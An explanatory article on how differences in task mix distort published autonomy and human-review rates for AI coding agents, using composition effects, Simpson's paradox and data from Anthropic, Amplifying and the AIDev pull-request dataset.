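# How task mix distorts comparisons of AI agent autonomy, and what standardization can correct

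## What an autonomy rate averages over

An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, while a plain chatbot only returns text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. Programming is the most common use of agents so far. A developer can describe a bug and leave the agent to find the cause, rewrite the code and submit the result, or can approve each step before it happens. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes coding agents as working anywhere from under close supervision to with nearly complete autonomy.

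Companies that sell AI agents and researchers who study them publish figures for how much of the agents' work is done without a person. "Autonomy" has two senses in this literature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it for the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, a design choice separate from the agent's capability. Anthropic uses it for something observed in a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. Published rates mostly measure autonomy in this second sense.

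An autonomy rate is the share of sessions, tasks or actions in which an agent worked without a stated kind of human involvement. Some rates measure the share of sessions in which the user turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time. Anthropic reports a rate of over 40% among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, with about 750 previous sessions. Other rates measure the share of individual actions, called tool calls, in which no human took part, such as editing one file or running one command. On GitHub, the usual unit is the pull request, a proposed code change that takes effect once somebody merges it into the project, and the rate is the share of merged pull requests that no human reviewed.

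Each of these is an average over whatever work users brought. Anthropic makes this point about another of its measures, the time Claude Code runs before it stops, which depends on how long users let the agent work, how difficult their tasks are and how efficient the product is. Any gap between two products reflects the same mix of factors. Arithmetic can isolate the contribution of the tasks if someone recorded what they were.

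### Task types, task mix and the crude rate

A task type is a category of work, such as quick edits or large refactors (restructuring code without changing what it does). Statisticians call such a category a stratum. A product's task mix is the share of its tasks in each type.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the task mix of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Fixing broken code made up 26% of sessions, writing new code 25%, operating software (which includes deploying and monitoring it) 17%, planning or exploring 14%, analysis and prose 13%, and testing code or directing other agents 5%. Over the seven months, fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. An autonomy rate for Claude Code could therefore have changed over that period even if users had supervised each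 kind of work as before.

A crude rate is computed over all tasks together, with no adjustment for what the tasks were. The term comes from epidemiology, where the crude death rate is the number of deaths in a population divided by its size. Miettinen's *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates* gives the example of a population of 556,100 people with 14,000 deaths in five years, or 5.0 deaths per 1,000 people per year. It shows that any crude rate is an average of the rates in the subgroups, weighted by subgroup size.

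The same relation holds for agents, and it takes one line to derive. Suppose users gave a product N tasks in all, of which n(k) were of type k, and the agent completed a(k) of those without human involvement. The crude rate R is the sum of all the a(k), divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by n(k) gives

R = Σ a(k) / N = Σ [n(k) / N] × [a(k) / n(k)] = Σ w(k) × r(k)

Σ means "add up over all task types". The weight w(k) = n(k)/N is the share of the product's tasks that belong to type k, so the weights sum to 1 and together make up the task mix. The factor r(k) = a(k)/n(k) is the autonomy rate within type k. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data as long as each task falls into exactly one type. It also implies that R cannot fall below the lowest r(k) or rise above the highest.

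### Equal rates, unequal totals

Suppose two hypothetical products, A and B, each receive 1,000 tasks. Both are autonomous on 90% of quick edits and 40% of large refactors, and they differ only in what their users ask for.

| | Quick edits | of which autonomous | Large refactors | of which autonomous | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 = 50% |
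| Product B | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |

A user who switched between A and B with the same task would notice no difference in autonomy, although the last column makes B look far more independent. The whole 30-point gap is a composition effect, the part of a difference between two crude rates that comes from different task mixes. The share of quick edits in B's work is 60 points higher than in A's, and quick edits have an autonomy rate 50 points above that of refactors, so the identity gives a gap of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

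With these two rates, a product whose share of quick edits is w has a crude rate of 0.4 + 0.5w. Depending on its customers, that rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90% with no change to the software or to how people supervise it. A composition effect occurs only if the products' task mixes differ and the autonomy rate differs between task types. If both products were autonomous on 60% of every type of task, changing the mix would not change either total.

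Task mix can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Suppose a third product, C, receives 80% quick edits, as B does, but is autonomous on only 55% of them and on 30% of refactors. Its crude rate is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%, the same as A's, although its users step in more often than A's on both kinds of work. With slightly different numbers, C's crude rate would be higher than A's even though C was less autonomous on both.

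Epidemiologists teach the same lesson using age groups instead of task types. Myers's *Standardization*, a unit of an occupational health course, compares a mainly young population with a mainly old one. The two have identical death rates within each age group, but their overall, or crude, death rates differ. OER Africa's *Crude and Specific Measures* gives the general rule that a crude measure depends on both the rates in the subgroups and how the population is distributed among them.

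### A published ranking without adjustment

Published comparisons of agents seldom include the columns that make the problem in the invented case easy to see. Amplifying tracks the output of coding agents on public GitHub. Its *Autonomy* (2026), for example, ranks products by the share of their merged pull requests that had a human reviewer. The table below gives the figures for 7 May to 5 June 2026 beside those for two later windows, which come from an update of the same page and from Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026).

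| Share of merged pull requests with a human reviewer | 7 May–5 June, significant repositories | 7 May–5 June, all repositories | 16 July–14 August, significant repositories | 30 July–28 August, significant repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Anysphere) | 87.5% | 60% | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 68.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Devin (Cognition) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 32% | 51.6% |
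| Codex (OpenAI) | 38.7% | 24.2% | 32% | 28.6% |
| Jules (Google) | 37.5% | 26.7% | n/a | 12.5% |
| Amazon Q Developer | 33.3% | 39.2% | 41.7% | n/a |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 24.2% | 44.4% | 30.5% |

Subtracting these percentages from 100% gives the autonomy rates. In the first window, 12.5% of Cursor's merged pull requests had no human reviewer, compared with 66.7% of Claude Code's.

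Each rate depends on several filters. Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a pull request as human-reviewed only when a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot appears on it. The main column covers "significant" repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), which are owned by an organisation or starred by at least ten users. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) explains that people working alone merge their own changes in throwaway projects, which would otherwise dominate the rate. Amplifying sampled 120 pull requests per product and prints a rate for significant repositories when there are at least ten qualifying pull requests from eight such repositories. Amazon Q Developer produces so few pull requests that its row covers a full year, and the overall rate excludes it.

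The samples are small. The overall rate of 55.7% reviewed in the first window comes from 230 pull requests. If the six products other than Amazon Q contributed equally, each would have about 38, and the 95% margin of error around a rate of 33% would be about 15 points in either direction. Consistent with this, Devin's rate went from 32% to 51.6% between two windows that overlap by about half, and Claude Code's went from 33.3% to 44.4% to 30.5% across windows. Cursor and Copilot stay above 70% throughout, so their distance from the rest is a stable feature of the sampled work, but the order among the others is mostly noise.

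A stable gap can still come from differences in task mix, and the table has no breakdown by task type to check this. One reason to suspect it is a dataset, cited by Amplifying itself, in which Claude Code's edits lean towards bug fixes, Codex's towards features and tests, and Cursor's towards larger patches. If people review large patches more often than small fixes, patch size explains some of Cursor's high review rate. Task type does matter for a related measure, the merge rate. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that developers accepted 84.0% of agents' routine maintenance changes but 55.4% of their performance improvements, though this isn't direct evidence about supervision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Codex's pull requests merge fastest, and suggests as one possible reason that people give Codex simpler and better-defined tasks.

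The comparison only partly controls for the kind of project. Devin's rate drops from 41.7% to 18.3% across all repositories, which takes it from third place to last, so the kind of repository clearly affects the rate. The filter for significant repositories removes the most obvious hobby projects, but it keeps popular projects with a single maintainer, where nobody else is available to review the work. Amplifying reports that only 10% of Jules's work is in repositories that organisations own, the lowest share among the six largest agents.

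The table also covers only part of what each product does. According to Amplifying, Cursor's background agents are the only part of that product that leaves a mark on pull requests, while work done in its editor appears under the developer's own name. The sample also includes only merged pull requests. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) puts the share that get merged at 91.5% for Claude Code and 66.4% for Cursor. The calculation therefore leaves out cases where a person reads an agent's proposal and rejects it, which is a strong form of human oversight.

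Amplifying nonetheless attributes the gap to confidence in the products, writing that "Trust, not volume, is where the agents actually diverge." That may be right, but product design would produce the same pattern. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Copilot's pull requests attract the most human reviews of five agents, and linked this to how closely GitHub has built Copilot into its own review pages. A different task mix would also produce the pattern. Without rates by task type, nobody can tell from the table how much each explanation contributes.

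### The same event in the same unit

If Amplifying had published rates by task type, one could recompute every product's total on a common task mix, provided the rates counted the same event in the same unit. Otherwise the r(k) in the identity would be different quantities with the same name, and no choice of weights would make them comparable.

Estimates of human involvement in Cursor's pull requests vary widely, partly because studies define involvement differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests. It counts human involvement only where feedback led to further changes or a reviewer added code, which happened in 1 of Cursor's 33 pull requests (3.0%). Amplifying, using a different sample, found a human reviewer on 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests. Its count includes colleagues who read a change and approve it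 as it stands, whereas the other study's does not. Cursor ranks among the most independent agents under the 2026 paper's definition and as the most supervised under Amplifying's.

Bots cause a similar mismatch, because automated tools now review a great deal of code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71.08% of the agent-written pull requests had some kind of review, but in 57.63% of those reviewed cases only other software had done the reviewing. About 29% of all the pull requests therefore had no review, and about 70% had no recorded human review. Amplifying publishes both kinds of count, with bot reviews included in its weekly series but not in the sampled table. Neither count captures a maintainer who looks over a change without commenting, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cautions that the absence of a recorded review doesn't rule this out.

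The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose a user has two sessions, one with 2 actions that she approves one by one and another with 98 actions that she lets run without approval. Her autonomy rate is 50% by session and 98% by action. Anthropic has to count by action for customers who build their own agents on its models, because it cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions, and it warns that this gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. For Claude Code, its own product, it can count whole sessions. Comparing the two kinds of figures would require recounting the underlying records under one definition.

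## How autonomy varies with the kind of task

The composition effect between products A and B arose because the example assumed that agents work alone much more often on simple tasks than on complex ones. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, has mixed evidence on that assumption. It found that agents were more autonomous on complex tasks than on simple ones in one dataset and less autonomous in another.

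### Two measures that point in opposite directions

One set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own software. The calls come from thousands of customers, and nearly half are for software engineering. Anthropic had Claude read each call with its surrounding instructions and conversation, then judge how complex the task was and whether a person was involved in some way. Editing a line of code counts as minimal complexity, while high-complexity tasks include writing a compiler and finding "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about.

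The other set consists of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, in which Anthropic counted each time the work stopped. The unit is the turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

On the API, a person took part in 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks and 67% on high-complexity tasks, so the autonomy rate rises from 13% to 33% as tasks get harder. In Claude Code, users interrupted more often on complex tasks, and Claude asked for clarification on them more than twice as often as on minimal tasks. Anthropic charts these rates but doesn't state them in its text. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI agents, reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked questions on 16.4% of turns and users interrupted on 7.1%.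 If the 16.4% figure is right, Claude asked questions on fewer than 8.2% of turns on minimal tasks.

| Measure | Unit | Minimal complexity | Highest complexity | Effect of complexity on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (public API) | Tool call | 87% | 67% | Raises it |
| Clarification questions by Claude (Claude Code) | Turn | Below 8.2% | 16.4% | Lowers it |
| Interruptions by the user (Claude Code) | Turn | Below 7.1% | 7.1% | Lowers it |

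To apply these rates to products A and B, suppose that large refactors, which make up 80% of A's work, count as tasks of the highest complexity, and that quick edits count as minimal. On the API measure, A's crude rate would be 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 33% = 29% and B's would be 17%, so A would look more autonomous by 12 points. If the measure were instead the share of turns that pass without a question from the agent, B would look more autonomous by 5 to 10 points, because that share is 83.6% on the most complex tasks and between 91.8% and 100% on minimal ones. The same difference in task mix can therefore favour either product, depending on which measure the publisher chooses.

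The two results are compatible because a complex task can contain many more actions. For example, an agent might take 2 actions in each of 100 turns on simple tasks and 20 actions in each of 100 turns on complex tasks. Suppose a person approves 174 of the 200 simple actions (87%) and 1,340 of the 2,000 complex ones (67%), and the agent asks a question in 8 of the simple turns and 16 of the complex ones. The question rate then doubles per turn but falls from 4% to 0.8% per action. The choice of unit can therefore reverse the direction of the comparison, even without any difference between API customers and Claude Code users.

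### How reliable the ratings are

Claude produced all of these ratings. Privacy constraints prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. In their manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript may contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when an agent moderates a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds on human involvement, which makes 13% and 33% lower bounds on autonomy.

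Such errors may well have widened the gap, since moderating a message sounds more like simple work than complex work, but they are unlikely to have created it. Even if Claude made no such errors on complex tasks, it would have had to mislabel about 60% of the unsupervised calls on minimal tasks for the two true rates to be equal.

The upper bound also covers only human involvement that is visible in the API call. A company's staff may check an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot observe. If they do this more often for complex work, which seems plausible, the API figures overstate agents' independence on hard tasks.

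### Why people take part in fewer steps of complex tasks

Anthropic offers two explanations for the API result. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users also tend to give agents more independence, and they may bring a disproportionate share of the complex tasks.

The best outside evidence on the number of steps is Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, a vendor of analytics for engineering teams. It defines supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active, and calls 30% or less low supervision. Among turns below the 90th percentile of length, 9% had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because someone who types for two minutes is active for two thirds of a three-minute turn but about 2% of a 90-minute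 one. This is close to what Anthropic has in mind, since a fixed amount of attention spreads over more work, and it doesn't require users to trust the agent more on long jobs.

Long turns aren't necessarily complex, though. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and tests to finish, and another that ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. So the evidence that supervision decreases as turns get longer only indirectly supports the claim that it decreases as tasks get harder.

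The explanation based on experience has two parts. The evidence covers only one of them, which is that Claude works more autonomously for more experienced users. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, about half the rate of the most experienced users. Anthropic's June study, which rates the expertise a user shows in each session, found that a prompt sets off about 5 actions by Claude in a typical novice session and about 12 in an expert session. This gap appears within every kind of work and every band of task value, so it can't come entirely from experts choosing different tasks.

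Anthropic estimates that each step up its five-level expertise scale adds 9% to the number of actions per prompt, after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Four steps would add about 41%, while the raw increase from the bottom of the scale to the top, from 5 actions to 12, is 140%. The comparison is rough, because a single coefficient may fit the ends of the scale badly, but it suggests that a good part of the raw gap reflects what experts work on, or when they work and with which model.

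Nobody has published the share of complex tasks that experienced users bring. Anthropic says it cannot measure how long API users have been using the tool. In a footnote, it also suggests that experienced Claude Code users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Separating the effects of complexity and experience would require the rate of human involvement for each combination of the two.

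Experience probably can't account for the whole 20-point gap. If the auto-approval figures are a rough stand-in for API behaviour, new users are autonomous 20% of the time and experienced users 40%. Experience alone would produce a 20-point gap only if every simple call came from a new user and every complex call from an experienced one. If experienced users made 70% of the complex calls and 30% of the simple ones, the gap would be 8 points.

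Another possible reason, which Anthropic doesn't list, is that the sample may include many tests of AI systems. The classifications don't distinguish these tests from real work, and several of the riskiest groups of calls look like security evaluations. A test that has an agent look for exploits would often run without a person by design. If the high-complexity group contains many such tests, some of the missing human involvement comes from how researchers set them up, and that part would not carry over to a company's refactors.

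### Breakdowns by kind of work

Anthropic also had Claude score the API calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions and a high score means that it operates independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. The table shows some of the groups it listed because their average autonomy or risk was high.

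| Group of tool calls | Average autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Routine checks on the status of computer systems | 8.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 |

Restaurant reservations and minor code changes score between 3 and 4 for autonomy. Sending reminders is hardly more complex than booking a table but scores about twice as high, probably because a schedule or an incoming event starts the reminder, while a person asks for the table. Two products could therefore have the same mix of simple and complex work but different crude rates because one handles more scheduled jobs. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing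 actions with one another.

The usual labels for code changes, such as feature, fix and refactor, seem to matter much less. Jellyfish Research sorted pull requests by type and compared the mix across turns of different lengths. Features made up 22–25% in every length group, fixes 25–27% and refactors 11–14%. The longest turns had about three points more feature work and two points less refactoring. Most of the longest turns had little supervision, so if developers supervised refactors much more closely than features, those turns should contain far fewer refactors than short turns do. The small difference suggests that developers don't, but this is an inference, because Jellyfish doesn't publish supervision by type of pull request, and it covers only turns that Jellyfish could link to a pull request. Adjusting a comparison of coding agents for these types could therefore leave most of the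 differences in autonomy unchanged.

Outside programming, the evidence is thinner. According to Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes automation from autonomy, defined there as how far users delegate decision-making to Claude, and illustrates the difference with translation, where autonomy is low. The related task of checking an original text or conferring with its author involves repeated back-and-forth in 65% of cases. A user can hand over a whole document for translation while leaving the model few decisions to make, so translation could rank high on one measure of independence and low on another.

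Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean an agent's capability, which doesn't change if a user approves every action. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its rate of completing tasks from start to finish exceeds a chosen threshold. Complexity here covers the number of distinct steps and how far they depend on one another. *Profiling Agent Autonomy*, a project page that also ties autonomy to task complexity, reports slightly higher autonomy in engineering and design tasks. Agents did better on self-contained activities than on finding information or coordinating with others. It adds that the tests in most fields cover only relatively simple tasks. An agent can't demonstrate a high level in a field without difficult tests, so the choice of tests distorts comparisons of capability scores, just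 as the choice of users distorts comparisons of crude rates.

### What a question from the agent counts as

The Claude Code result depends on counting an agent's question as a loss of autonomy, which not all researchers do. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a model to score agents from 1 ("Did Not Complete") to 5 ("Autonomous Completion"). The model is instructed not to penalise questions about essential information that the agent could not have known in advance, and to lower the score only for unnecessary steering by the user.

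Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gathering diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%, asking for missing credentials or access in 12%, and seeking approval before acting in 11%. Requests for credentials or access would not count against an agent on the open-source scale, because it can't guess a password, and some requests for clarification might not either. If all the additional questions on complex tasks were ones the agent couldn't answer itself, autonomy on that scale would not fall with complexity, but Anthropic doesn't publish the reasons by complexity. It also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

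Interruptions are also hard to interpret. In 32% of them, users gave missing context or corrections, which is clearly supervision. In another 14%, users had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, which is weak evidence about whether the agent needed supervision.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-level scale that runs from an AI that handles the task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. Several levels describe what the AI needs for good results, but the model that assigns the levels is asked how much control the human has in the conversation. If a user watches every step of a job that the agent could have done alone, the conversation fits the lowest level by the first criterion and the highest by the second. Any breakdown by task type that uses this scale would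 have the same ambiguity.

### When the mix changes over time

Anthropic considers a shift in Claude Code's task mix one possible reason the length of its turns changed. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has fallen somewhat since mid-January.

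Anthropic suggests two causes for the fall and expects that both contributed, along with others it hasn't identified. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in a larger and more varied set of sessions. People also came back from the holidays and may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space noted that the fall coincided with the arrival of new users, but it also reported a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the model is another possible cause.

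New users alone could have caused the fall. Suppose that newcomers account for half of all turns after the doubling and never run a very long one. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile drops even though established users have not changed anything. Jellyfish Research's data on session length gives a rough idea of the size of the drop. The 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale, 0.2% of sessions last longer than about 65 minutes, which is nearly a third below the 99.9th percentile. Real newcomers would run some long turns, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still explain a moderate decline.

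Median turn length stayed stable, so the increase up to January came from a small number of very long turns. The rise was also smooth across model releases, which is evidence against sudden jumps in capability as its main cause. But the published data combine all users in a single curve, so they can't separate the effects of new users, different projects and changes in the model. Anthropic also offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which shortens turns without any change in supervision. Tracking people who already used Claude Code in December through to February would show whether their longest turns got shorter. If they didn't, new users would explain the fall after January. If they did, the next step would be to break down those people's tasks. Anthropic already tracks how long each account has existed, since it publishes auto-approval rates by account age.

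Anthropic's figures for its own staff have a similar ambiguity. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. The success figure compares tasks of similar difficulty, but the intervention figure averages over all sessions, so some of its decline could come from staff giving the agent different work.

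For ordinary chat conversations, Anthropic did publish a breakdown that helps to separate these causes. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tracked the directive share, the share of conversations in which the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. They compared collaboration patterns across groups of occupations, using only tasks with at least 100 observations. Use had shifted somewhat towards design, management and education, but the return to more collaborative use was broad-based, so the change in mix can't fully explain it. They suggest new product features, including file creation and persistent memory, as one possible cause, since these may have encouraged people to work with Claude more interactively.

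## When the total reverses the order found within task types

A difference in task mix can hide a product's lead, as it did when product C tied with product A despite being less autonomous on both types of task. A larger difference can reverse the comparison, so that the product with the higher autonomy rate on every type of task has the lower crude rate.

### The reversal in numbers

Product A is still autonomous on 90% of quick edits and 40% of large refactors, but B's rates are now lower, at 80% and 30%. B's users still ask mostly for quick edits.

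| | Quick edits | of which autonomous | Large refactors | of which autonomous | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 = 50% |
| Product B | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 700 of 1,000 = 70% |
| A's lead | | +10 points | | +10 points | −20 points |

A leads by 10 points on each type of task but trails by 20 points overall. A developer would step in less often with A on any type of task, but a ranking by crude rate would put B first. This is because most of A's tasks are refactors, where its rate is 40%, while most of B's are quick edits, where its rate is 80%.

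Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson (1899) and George Yule (1903) first pointed it out, and its name comes from a short paper Simpson published in 1951. In Simpson's example of 52 patients, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered, yet treated patients did better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women, who recovered less often than men, made up about two thirds of the treated group but fewer than half of the untreated one.

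Under the exact definition, one product's rate is at least as high as the other's in every task type, its crude rate is no higher than the other's, and at least one of these comparisons is not a tie. The definition therefore includes products with equal rates in every task type but different crude rates, a case called Yule's association paradox. It also includes Simpson's patients, whose crude rates are equal. In a full reversal, as in the table above, none of these comparisons is a tie.

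"Every task type" can only mean every type in which both products have data, their common support. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) includes this restriction in its definition.

Some researchers also use the term "Simpson's paradox" for a partial reversal, in which the total reverses the order found in most task types but not all. This can happen even when both products have the same task mix, because the more autonomous product may differ from one task type to another. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates these differing effects from an imbalance in the mix and adds that the two may occur together. After a full reversal, a buyer knows that A is more autonomous on every task type compared, but after a partial one, which product is more autonomous depends on the buyer's tasks.

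### How different the task mixes have to be

With two task types and a constant gap, a short derivation gives the exact condition for a reversal. Let w_A and w_B be the shares of quick edits in each product's work. Let q and f be B's autonomy rates on quick edits and refactors, and suppose A's rate is higher by d on both. The crude rates are then

R_A = w_A × (q + d) + (1 − w_A) × (f + d) = f + d + w_A × (q − f)

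R_B = w_B × q + (1 − w_B) × f = f + w_B × (q − f)

and subtracting one from the other gives

R_A − R_B = d + (w_A − w_B) × (q − f)

The total gap equals the gap within each type, d, plus the difference in quick-edit share times the difference between the two types' rates. In the table, d is 10 points, A's share of quick edits is 60 points lower than B's, and the rate for quick edits is 50 points higher than the rate for refactors. The total gap is therefore 10 − 0.6 × 50 = −20 points.

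A falls behind only if the second term is larger than the first, which requires B's share of quick edits to exceed A's by more than d / (q − f). Here the threshold is 10/50, or 20 percentage points. If B's share were 40% instead of 80%, its crude rate would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, the same as A's.

| A's lead within each type | Difference in mix needed if the types' rates are 50 points apart | Difference in mix needed if they are 20 points apart |
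|---|---|---|
| 2 points | more than 4 points | more than 10 points |
| 5 points | more than 10 points | more than 25 points |
| 10 points | more than 20 points | more than 50 points |
| 20 points | more than 40 points | no reversal possible |

A small lead is easily reversed in the total, but a large one is reversed only if the products do very different work and the type of work strongly affects autonomy. The last cell of the table follows because two shares cannot differ by more than 100 points. A reversal is therefore possible only if q − f is larger than d, which means that B's rate on quick edits must be higher than A's rate on refactors.

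The same limit holds for any number of task types and for leads that vary by type. A crude rate always lies between a product's lowest and highest rates by type, so a product whose lowest rate is above its rival's highest will lead under every mix. If the mixes are identical, a product that leads in every type also leads overall. Randomly assigning tasks to products would make the mixes roughly equal and so prevent a reversal.

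In Anthropic's API data, the autonomy rate was 20 points higher on the most complex tasks than on the simplest. If two products each had that gap and one led by 10 points at every level of complexity, the leader's overall rate would be lower only if its share of complex work were more than 50 points smaller. A difference that large is plausible between a tool that sends reminders and one that writes software, but less so between two coding agents.

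### Pooling five coding agents

The closest real examples come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests opened by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, for which the dataset also includes comments, reviews and commits. The products have changed a great deal since, so the figures describe how people used them in mid-2025.

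*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, an earlier paper by the same team (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), explains how they found the pull requests. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names in the branch name, Devin uses a bot account, and Claude Code adds a line crediting itself as co-author. GPT-4.1-mini then assigned each pull request one of 11 task types, such as feature, fix or documentation, based on its title and description. AIDev doesn't record how closely people supervised the agents, so most studies of the dataset analyse the merge rate, which is not an autonomy rate.

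In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the subset to examine whether human involvement goes with a higher merge rate. They counted a pull request as collaborative if at least one commit credited a co-author, and as autonomous otherwise. Collaborative pull requests had a merge rate of 53.8% and autonomous ones 79.8%, which makes human help look harmful. The order mostly reverses when the pull requests are broken down by agent.

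| | Pull requests | Share with a co-author | Merge rate with a co-author | Merge rate without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |
| All five | 33,596 | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% | −26.0 |

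Codex causes the reversal. It wrote about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author, so their pooled merge rate of 79.8% is close to Codex's own. Copilot and Devin, whose merge rates are much lower, wrote about 84% of those with a co-author. The pooled comparison is therefore mostly between Codex and the other two agents. Without Codex, the pooled merge rate is higher for pull requests with a co-author, at about 53% compared with 33% for those without.

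Yu and colleagues call this a textbook case, and it meets their own definition, which requires a reversal in most groups. By the stricter definition it is a partial reversal, because Codex, which accounts for 65% of the data, has a gap in the same direction as the pooled result. The gaps for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for a reversal comes from two of the five agents. The study groups the data by agent and doesn't control for task type, so it shows that pooling can change a comparison in real data but gives no evidence that task mix can reverse a ranking of products.

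### What further controls did to the result

The positive gaps within agents shrank when Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository. They used 391 combinations of repository and agent that contained both kinds of pull request, 12,301 pull requests in all. Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Cursor's was 2.1 points, Claude Code's 7.4 and Codex's 2.5, and none of the four was statistically distinguishable from zero. Codex's gap also changed sign, but three repositories supplied 69% of its pull requests in this comparison.

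Copilot still had a gap of 36.2 points, much of which seems to come from unfinished work. Its pull requests without a co-author typically had one commit (a saved set of changes), compared with four for the others, and more than half had titles marking them as work in progress. Adjusting for the number of commits reduced the gap to 24.4 points. Among pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

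That last figure is weak evidence that co-authorship makes no difference for Copilot. Only 38 of its pull requests without a co-author had more than one commit, and the researchers estimate that with a sample of that size they could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. A colleague who joins in may also add commits, so adjusting for the number of commits could remove part of the effect under study.

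Co-author lines are a flawed measure of human involvement because those for Codex and Claude Code often name the agent itself, while at least 99% of those for Copilot, Cursor and Devin give a person's email address. Yu and colleagues also measured involvement by whether the accounts that wrote and applied each commit belonged to humans or bots. By that measure, the merge rate was 82.0% for the 23,200 pull requests in which both accounts were human and 47.6% for the 10,028 in which both were bots.

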